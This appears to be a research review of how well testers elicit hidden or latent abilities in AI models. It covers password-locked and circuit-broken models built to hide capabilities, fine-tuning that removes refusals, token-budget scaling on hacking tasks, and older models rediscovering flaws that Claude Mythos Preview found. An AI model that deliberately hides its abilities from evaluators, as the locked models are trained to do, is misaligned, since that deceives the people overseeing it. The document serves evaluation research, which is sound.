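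According to the team's forum post on *The Elicitation Game*, many methods recovered the password-locked models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, and combinations of methods did better than single ones. The circuit-broken models' ability was somewhat harder to recover, but combinations still worked fairly well. On programming tasks, prompting failed on the circuit-broken models, and only two methods worked, fine-tuning on the task and training the model not to refuse requests. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, was less effective than the other methods. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

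Neither study settles how well these methods would work on an ability that nobody hid. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to be good at each task before locking them, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. When they trained small models to be locked from the start, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. Someone who had worked on earlier locked models commented under the Alignment Forum post on *The Elicitation Game* that the new ones seemed much easier to unlock. Neither solved examples in the prompt nor simple jailbreaks had unlocked the commenter's own mathematics model.

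*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that password-locked models are easy to unlock with prompts or further training, so a method may succeed on them only because the lock is weak. The paper describes models trained in stages to resist first prompting and then further training. It also warns that aggressive locking may destroy the ability testers are looking for.

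### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Because released weights can't be recalled, the company first tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a nearly final version to score as high as possible on biology and cybersecurity tests. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, training methods as good as OpenAI's and a computing budget of more than a million dollars.

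The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 in cybersecurity. In biology, it scored one point above o3 on one internal test and below it on the others. On four outside biology tests, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach "High" in either field.

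The gap was still very large on one set of biology questions, where the release candidate scored zero because it refused to answer, but scored above the human experts after fine-tuning. Testing the model as released would have measured its refusals rather than its knowledge. It remained worse than the experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that task. Voting among many answers didn't help in biology, and changes to the scaffold did little to improve its cybersecurity results. OpenAI had expected only limited gains because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

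Wallace and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model was generally slightly better at biology than the other open-weight models. Those models had no such fine-tuning, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the capabilities people could already download. The worst-case estimate also assumes the data, training methods and teacher models of August 2025, but anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model with later ones.

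## Older and newer models given larger token budgets

Anyone who can use a model can give it a larger token budget without writing a new prompt or changing the weights. Testers can give old and new models the same increase, which makes budgets a good way to compare elicitation gaps across generations. Newer models seem to gain less than older ones from well-known prompting techniques. On hacking tasks, however, Britain's AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones from larger budgets, though the result depends on how the extra tokens are used.

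### Budgets of 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes experiments by AISI and Irregular, a security company. Each organization tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own unpublished hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

An agent rereads its history before each command, and that text counts toward the token budget every time. With a history of 100,000 tokens, a budget of 50 million tokens allows about 500 commands. The history also has to fit in the model's context window, which is the most text the model can read at once. AISI therefore used compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary.

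Larger budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, and the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at AISI's token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model with a success rate of 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, reaching 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, which means a budget of about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. The numbers are only an example, and the pattern has to break down before 100%, but they show how quickly the budget needed for further gains grows.

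AISI's later article *More compute, more capability* helps explain why the gains are so regular. For 78 hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. Tasks that take a skilled person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. If a benchmark has similar numbers of one-hour, two-hour and four-hour tasks, each doubling of the token budget makes a similar number of additional tasks solvable.

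AISI had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and couldn't fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. The March study also covered only hacking. AISI mentions METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue for all software engineering tasks, and *Beyond Success Rate* reports that attack and defence tasks respond differently to larger budgets.

A higher success rate isn't always better value. Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's illustration, one attempt in 20 succeeds with the small budget, so each success takes an average of at most 40 million tokens. With the large budget, 30 attempts in 100 succeed. If each of the 70 failures uses the full 50 million tokens, each success takes an average of at least 117 million. Many short attempts would therefore use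 fewer tokens per success, provided that short attempts can solve the task at all. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends using cost per success to check whether an older or smaller model offers better value than a newer one.

### Twelve models and seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The main experiment ran six of them (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The results on two hacking benchmarks come from earlier AISI tests with a similar set-up, in which ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises and five attempted a simulated company network called The Last Ones.

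Every model in the main experiment used the same simple ReAct scaffold, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens depending on the benchmark. Compaction began when the history passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half of the runs, the only feedback was that the answer had been saved. In the other half, the model received feedback on whether the answer was right, or how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Each model had five runs of each kind per task.

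The results take the form of inference scaling curves, which show how the score rises with the number of tokens used. (Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.) For run *i*, let *sᵢ* be the best score and *κᵢ* the number of tokens used when the run first reached that score. The run's curve is

*Sᵢ*(*t*) = *sᵢ* if *t* ≥ *κᵢ*, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve for a benchmark is the average of *Sᵢ*(*t*) over all runs. On pass-or-fail tasks, a height of 0.4 at one million tokens means that 40% of runs had produced a correct answer by then. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget, assuming that a tighter limit wouldn't have changed how the model worked.

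The curves can't fall, even if a model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The curves therefore show whether a model found a right answer at some point, which is easier than finding one and keeping it.

The table compares the largest budget in common use with the limit in the study. The gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

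| Benchmark | Usual budget | Study's limit | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 0.3 |
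| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.03 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the token budget grew by little more than a third. Scores rose more per doubling of the budget on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. A model writing code can run it to check its work, but a model answering medical questions without tools has no way to check its answers.

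The FrontierMath figure is imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems. The gain also varied widely between models, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro may have been close to their maximum. OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and the six models averaged 67% at the full budget. The models could also submit more than one answer, another change from common practice. This added 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all of it within the usual budget, so the 0.3 points alone understate how much better elicitation helps there.

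### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves harder tasks, needs fewer tokens, or succeeds more often on tasks that older models solve only sometimes. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, efficiency, and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Efficiency is the number of tokens a model writes to solve a task within its reach. Reliability is the share of runs in which a model solves a task within its reach.

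The next table gives the paper's estimates of the change from the oldest to the newest model on each benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty. The changes in tokens are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Tokens written per solution | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | +48.8 | −75% | +21.8 |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | −33% | +14.6 |
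| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | −19% | +10.2 |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | no clear change | +60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | no clear change | +22.3 |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | −49% | no clear change |

Reach matters most for judging an older model. If the model can't solve a task in two runs even with a very large budget, more tokens in the same scaffold probably won't help much. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking exercises, most of the improvement was on harder tasks.

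An older model can need more tokens than a newer one to do the same task. On the 27 hacking exercises that all ten models could solve, the newest model wrote about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest. A tight limit can therefore cut off an older model on tasks it could have finished, so small budgets can understate older models' abilities too.

Low reliability matters less where software can check the answer, as with a flag, because repeated attempts can make up for it.

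According to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Testing only the newest model would therefore miss some tasks that older models do better.

### Do newer models gain more from longer runs?

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how fast each model's curve rose once the model had begun to solve tasks, and calculated the rank correlation between that speed and the model's release date. The correlation would be 1 if every newer model gained faster than every older one, and 0 if there were no pattern. It was 0.94 on the hacking exercises, 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks.

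With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.87 to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Only the hacking result, which covers ten models, clearly passes the test. AISI's statement that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra tokens is therefore well supported for hacking, plausible for mathematics and command-line work, and unsupported for the rest.

Larger token budgets on hacking tasks also change estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI's time horizons use a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the best current models, it rose from about two hours to about 14. Over the past year's models, AISI's trend line is about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so the horizon doubles in about five-eighths of the time.

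The direction of the result is easier to trust than the exact figures, including the 60%, because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had reported that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons.

### Separate attempts help older models more

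The same number of tokens can be used for one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. It added 6.3 points on TerminalBench and 2.8 points each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

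HealthBench showed the largest gain, from 50.1% to 78.4%, but a language model graded the answers, and its scores often differed from those of stronger graders. The paper argues that these errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions. That argument seems wrong for this comparison, since one mistakenly high grade among ten is enough to count the task as solved.

On all five benchmarks, splitting the token budget into several short runs tended to help newer models less, the reverse of the pattern for long runs on hacking tasks. The correlations between this benefit and release date ranged from −0.33 to −0.73. None is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own, and part of the pattern is a ceiling effect. But on FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, which a ceiling effect can't explain.

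One plausible reason is that newer models are better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, so they benefit more from a longer run than from a fresh start. An older model that has gone wrong may do better if it starts again. Whether older models have the larger elicitation gap therefore depends partly on whether the tester allows more tokens per attempt or more attempts.

### Where older models levelled off

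McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if it gains less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling before the limit. With 12 FrontierMath problems, a single new success would exceed that threshold. A flat FrontierMath curve therefore means that no run found a first correct answer in the second half of the token range.

On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models in the main experiment, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. The difference was less clear in the runs without feedback. On TerminalBench, none of the six models had levelled off by 10 million tokens. On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. Models that are still improving have no final score to report. METR (2026), in a July note on measuring ability, likewise points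 out that a model's score at its plateau isn't well defined if the score never levels off.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4 was still improving at the limit of 5 million tokens when it was told whether its answers were right, even though GPT-5.4, released ten months later, had levelled off. Without that feedback, Opus 4 levelled off too.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the whole simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its average was still rising when it reached the limit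 of 100 million tokens.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved at a different point in training. It completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the two checkpoints share a name, a score for "Mythos Preview" is ambiguous even when the report gives the scaffold and budget.

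McFadyen and colleagues used the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Its curve and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of their five models, both levelled off before 100 million tokens, while the three models released between them were still improving. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 probably levelled off because it couldn't get further, and Mythos Preview because it was already near the top. A run can't score higher than 32 steps, so once most of Mythos Preview's runs had completed them all, its average had little room to rise.

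No model completed the simulation with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, which AISI used for many of its earlier runs, neither Sonnet 4.5 nor Mythos Preview would have completed it, and their results would have differed only in the number of steps.

AISI has since built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, a network with stronger security, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI ran all three with their safeguards against hacking turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With a limit of 50 million tokens, which had seemed large in March, at least half of its runs would therefore have failed.

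### Does the plateau belong to the model or the test?

Many runs in the main experiment ended long before the budget ran out. To save money, software stopped a run when another language model judged that three or more answers in a row were equivalent. In the FrontierMath runs with feedback, this rule ended about 86% of the runs that failed, and only 5% of all runs used their full 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the rule ended 99% of the failed runs. The curves level off partly because few runs are still going.

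The rule may have made little difference, since a model that keeps giving the same answer is unlikely to find a better one by continuing. But fresh starts did help some of the models that levelled off. Splitting the FrontierMath budget into ten runs, with no increase in total tokens, added 2.8 points on average across six models, although it lowered the scores of the three newest. The other three, Opus 4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, must therefore have gained more than 5.6 points on average. At least part of these three models' plateau came from giving all the tokens to one run.

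Compaction may also hold models back, because a summary can drop a detail that the agent needs later. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested four current agents, including Codex and Claude Code, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The tasks were open-ended problems, such as making a program faster, and had a continuous score so the researchers could follow progress throughout a session.

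They compared each agent with the simple alternative of making independent attempts and keeping the best one. Suppose one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten has 10 to 1 odds of winning, which correspond to 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task.

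The agents often beat that rate at first, but fell to it or below after compaction had replaced their history a few times. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than using them in one long session, so the split run would win about 82% of comparisons between the two. Ten sessions did worse than three, so sessions can also be too short. Liu and colleagues tested only models from 2026, but their result is a good reason not to treat a plateau in one long run as the limit of a model's ability.

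The scaffold is another possible cause. Starace found on GAIA that a design that suits one model can halve another's score. McFadyen and colleagues used only one simple design and call their results a conservative lower bound.

### What about models from the GPT-4 era?

The oldest model in McFadyen and colleagues' study is o3, released in April 2025, and they had results for it only on the hacking exercises. An "older" model in these comparisons therefore came out at most about a year before the newest. The study includes no version of GPT-3, GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

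AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on The Last Ones ten times each. It gave both models 10 million tokens per attempt, a tenth of the newest models' budget. The Decoder, describing AISI's chart, says that older models such as GPT-4o "flatten out early". This suggests that a larger budget alone would have helped GPT-4o little in that scaffold, though it doesn't rule out progress with a better scaffold.

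Other evidence also suggests that longer runs would bring small gains. AISI says that until recently, many models soon stopped improving because they lost track of their progress and couldn't recover from mistakes. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. But a scaffold can help models keep track of their progress and recover from mistakes. Palisade's better scaffold nearly doubled the number of InterCode-CTF exercises that GPT-4o solved, with half as many attempts. An early plateau with the basic scaffold would therefore have been a poor guide to GPT-4o's ability.

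McFadyen and colleagues' set-up would also need changes before GPT-4o could use it. They chose to start compaction at 130,000 tokens because every model in their study had a context window of at least 200,000. GPT-4o's window holds 128,000, so it would fill up before the first summary. GPT-4o would need earlier and more frequent summaries, and would lose more detail as a result.

Retesting an old model doesn't always raise its score. When METR (2026) switched to new tasks and new test software in *Time Horizon 1.1*, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because both the tasks and the software changed, these numbers don't measure the effect of a larger budget. They do show that part of the measured gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 depends on the choice of tasks.

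A direct test would give GPT-4o the same 71 hacking exercises and 50 million tokens, once in a single long run and once split into many short ones, with a scaffold suited to its smaller context window. In March, AISI reported an average cost of $10 per run. At that rate, five runs at each exercise would cost about $3,550 for each of the two set-ups, although GPT-4o's prices differ from those of the models AISI tested.

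## Older models on vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic described several flaws the model had found that maintainers had already repaired, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Two security companies, AISLE and Vidoc Security, then reported that publicly available models could find some of the same flaws. Restricting the new model achieves less if older models can do the same work with better elicitation.

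Both companies sell systems that use AI models to find flaws, so they benefit from their shared conclusion that the system around the model matters more than the model. Anthropic also benefits if its model looks exceptional. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers.

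Most of the models in the two tests were months old. OpenAI's gpt-oss models had been available for eight months, and Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 for longer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were newer, released in February and March.

### Four steps

Finding and using a flaw takes several steps, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. The steps are searching a large codebase for the parts worth reading, recognising a flaw there, confirming that it is real, and, for an attack, building a working exploit.

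Anthropic's work with Mythos Preview covered all four. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files in Claude Code, starting with the highest rated. Each copy could run and debug the program to check suspected flaws, and a final copy reviewed the reports.

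About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A test that starts with the right file therefore avoids most of the total cost.

### AISLE's test of isolated code

The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is a buffer overflow in a single function, a short named part of a program. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight models that function, so they did not have to search for it. He also gave them some background on where its input came from and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Each model answered once, without tools.

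All eight models found the flaw: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, Codestral 2508 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw, which involves an integer overflow, was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b explained all of it, and Kimi K2 explained most of it. Qwen3 32B called the code "robust". Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints about what to consider.

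Another test used a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave the right answer, while gpt-oss-120b and most of the Claude and GPT models reported a flaw. Fort describes this as close to inverse scaling, in which smaller models do better than larger ones. His full results are more mixed, since OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right every time and several of the smallest commercial models were wrong. He first ran the test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 passes it.

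He claims more broadly that no model is best at every security task. The results fit that claim, but some of the changes in ranking may be luck, because each task used only one piece of code and each model often answered only once.

Fort also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible answers, but nobody built or ran an exploit. His test therefore covered recognising a flaw and describing how to exploit it, but not searching for flaws.

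### False alarms on repaired code

After Fort published his results, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the original and repaired versions.

| Model | Flawed version flagged | Repaired version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
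| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

An appendix adds a few runs with Gemma 4 31B, which bring the totals to 20 of 20 and 13 of 19.

Suppose someone uses these models to scan 1,000 snippets of code, one of which has a real flaw. At the rates in the table, the scan finds the flaw and also flags 12/18 of the other 999 snippets:

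999 × 12/18 = 666.

Only one of the 667 alarms is real, or about 0.15%. Half the alarms would be real only if the models wrongly flagged about one clean snippet in 1,000.

A real scan would probably do better than this. The repaired function still looks very much like the flawed one, which makes it an unusually hard case, and a prompt that asks for vulnerabilities encourages a model to report one. The models also varied widely around the average. gpt-oss-120b was right all three times, but a model that wrongly flagged 60% of repaired code would still get three right in a row about 6% of the time.

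Fort argues that the surrounding system has to catch false alarms. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *System Over Model* presented a simple scanner that does this. It calls a model once to write a briefing on a file, again to look for flaws, and then over several rounds to review each finding. Three of the six models (the two gpt-oss models and Qwen3 32B) were in both tests. With the scanner, they reported the flaw in the repaired code in one of nine runs, down from four, but they also found it in the unrepaired code in only six of nine runs, down from all nine.

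The comparison isn't exact, because the scanner had to read a whole file of 1,653 lines. Fort also counted only reports of this flaw, so the score excludes any other false alarms in the file.

Running the program confirms a memory error more reliably than asking a model to reread the code. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic sent Firefox 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. An older model with the right tools can therefore produce reports with almost no false alarms. Running the program works less well for logic errors, such as a faulty certificate check, because they don't cause a crash or anything else that software can easily detect.

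### Vidoc's test in a coding agent

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test closer to real use. Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the open-source agent OpenCode. It gave each model the right file, and the model divided that file into chunks. A separate agent examined each chunk and could read any other file in the project. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks.

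| Software | Type of flaw | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Buffer overflow | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 |
| Botan | Certificate trust | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Integer overflow | Found in 3 of 3 | Missed in 3 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Memory error | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL | Certificate validation | Partial | Partial |

At least one model found three of the five flaws. "Partial" means a run produced useful information without identifying the flaw. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model looked at the right code and noticed that a check was missing, but it misidentified the check and therefore the consequence.

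Vidoc tested whether models could recognize a vulnerability and find it within a given file, but not whether they could find the right file. It didn't try to build an exploit. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc doesn't say how many findings were false, which matters because dozens of agents were each looking for something to report in the same file.

### Does choosing the code give away the answer?

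Critics replied that pointing a model at the flaw supplies most of the answer. One critic, Semgrep, also sells software for finding flaws. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. Each model had eight attempts with the whole file and eight with only the flawed function. The prompt was a simple request to find the vulnerability.

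When the models were given whole files, only 3 of 80 answers identified the right flaw as the main finding, and all three explained it incompletely. Most models did far better when given only the relevant function. In one answer, DeepSeek R1 listed every component of the OpenBSD flaw but then labeled the code safe.

Vidoc and Semgrep both tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on these two flaws. The table shows how often each model found each one. For Semgrep, the table counts answers that gave the flaw as the main finding and explained it at least partly correctly. Vidoc judged the explanation more strictly.

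| Set-up | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Vidoc, file split by the model | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Semgrep, function alone | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Semgrep concluded that none of the five models it tested could find the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". That seems too strong for Opus 4.6, which found both flaws in every Vidoc run without a person choosing the lines for it. Its failures on whole files therefore seem to be largely an elicitation gap, which Vidoc closed by having the model split up the file.

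Part of the difference comes from the scoring. In seven of its eight whole-file answers on FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function, but only after presenting a different flaw. Vidoc's agents each reported on their own chunk, so the right finding didn't have to rank above the others, though someone would still have to pick it out from them.

Fort replies to the critics that a good scaffold narrows the search by itself, and he points out that Anthropic's system also directs its agents to particular files. But he accepts that results on isolated functions are an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. Vidoc's results support his argument in the case of Opus 4.6, but the evidence for small and open-weight models is weaker.

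David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the relevant files for six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, and three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found the assigned flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw every time in Fort's tests and explained most of the OpenBSD one, but when David and Gervais gave it whole files, it missed both in all three attempts. It reported more candidate flaws than either of the other models, but none was the assigned flaw.

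These scores are also lower bounds, because each stage had at most 20 turns and 250,000 input tokens, compared with the 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's hacking tests. It is unclear which Claude model David and Gervais used, because the identifier they give for "Opus 4.7" belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from AISLE itself, gave ten small models the files containing 95 flaws that AISLE's system had found. In four passes, the best model found 65 of the flaws, gpt-oss-120b found 52 and gpt-oss-20b found 40. On average, a single pass found about two-thirds as many flaws as four passes, so repeated attempts helped here, as they did in the hacking exercises.

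The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels. Every task contained a known flaw, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms on clean code. AISLE chose the flaws and designed the scanner. The models may also have seen the published flaws in training.

### Searches of whole codebases

Fort also ran his scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. Hundreds of findings remained after the automatic review. He ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants. Several were real and previously unreported, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. This scan, another of OpenBSD and all the smaller experiments together cost less than $100.

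A cheap model can therefore find new flaws by reading everything. But the experiment doesn't show that it would have found Mythos Preview's FreeBSD flaw by doing so, because Fort tested for that flaw only with the right file. AISLE's later article *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* claims that the scanner reproduced the flaw when run on the full kernel, which goes further than the experiment Fort had described.

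Fort argues that the scope makes no difference, because the scanner handles every file separately. That is reasonable for detecting the flaw, but in a full scan the finding would also have to rank among the top 30 to 40 out of hundreds for anyone to look at it.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B on the roughly 50 files of the FreeBSD subsystem that contains the flaw. At first, both models seemed to miss it. Gemma's run ended with 30 findings. The researcher read them all and found only one real defect, which was unrelated to the flaw he was looking for.

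The miss was mostly bad luck. When clearbluejar scanned the flawed file again, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs. gpt-oss-20b had spotted the flaw but rejected it on review, and when he repeated that review 14 times, the flaw passed 11 times. The false alarms were more persistent. He added a stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, which cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's from 21 to 4. The known flaw passed the new stage every time he tested it.

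He designed that stage after seeing the false alarms it was meant to remove, so it might remove fewer in other code. He also teaches a course on such systems. Still, his experiments cost about $12 in total, and anyone with a suitable graphics card can run both models at home.

Other studies also suggest that the scaffold can matter more than a small difference in model age. *Antaeus* (2026) presents a system that searches whole projects for logic flaws, which found 20 of 35 known flaws with both Opus 4.7 and the newer Opus 4.8. With GPT-5.4 it found 14, while the best alternative set-up found 13. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that an agent using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro found a wolfSSL flaw, first reported by Mythos Preview, in 2.25 hours for $1.39. This result covers only one flaw, which was already public.

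Newer scaffolds may also have reduced false alarms. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) covers 24 combinations of models and agent software, all in the same scaffold and on real code. Between 5.5% and 34.5% of their security reports were false. These rates aren't directly comparable with Fort's 12 of 18, which is a share of clean code wrongly flagged. But even in the worst case, about two-thirds of the reports were real, a far higher share than in Gemma's first list of 30.

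Mythos Preview doesn't lead on every type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked it 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found in one class of access-control errors. A Claude model from the previous generation found 69% more. However, Mythos Preview ran in a product set up to look for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored it by a different method from the others.

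### Building a working exploit

The largest measured difference between Mythos Preview and older models is in writing exploits, which neither AISLE nor Vidoc tested. Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two. Each attempt started from a known crash, so the benchmark doesn't measure skill at finding flaws.

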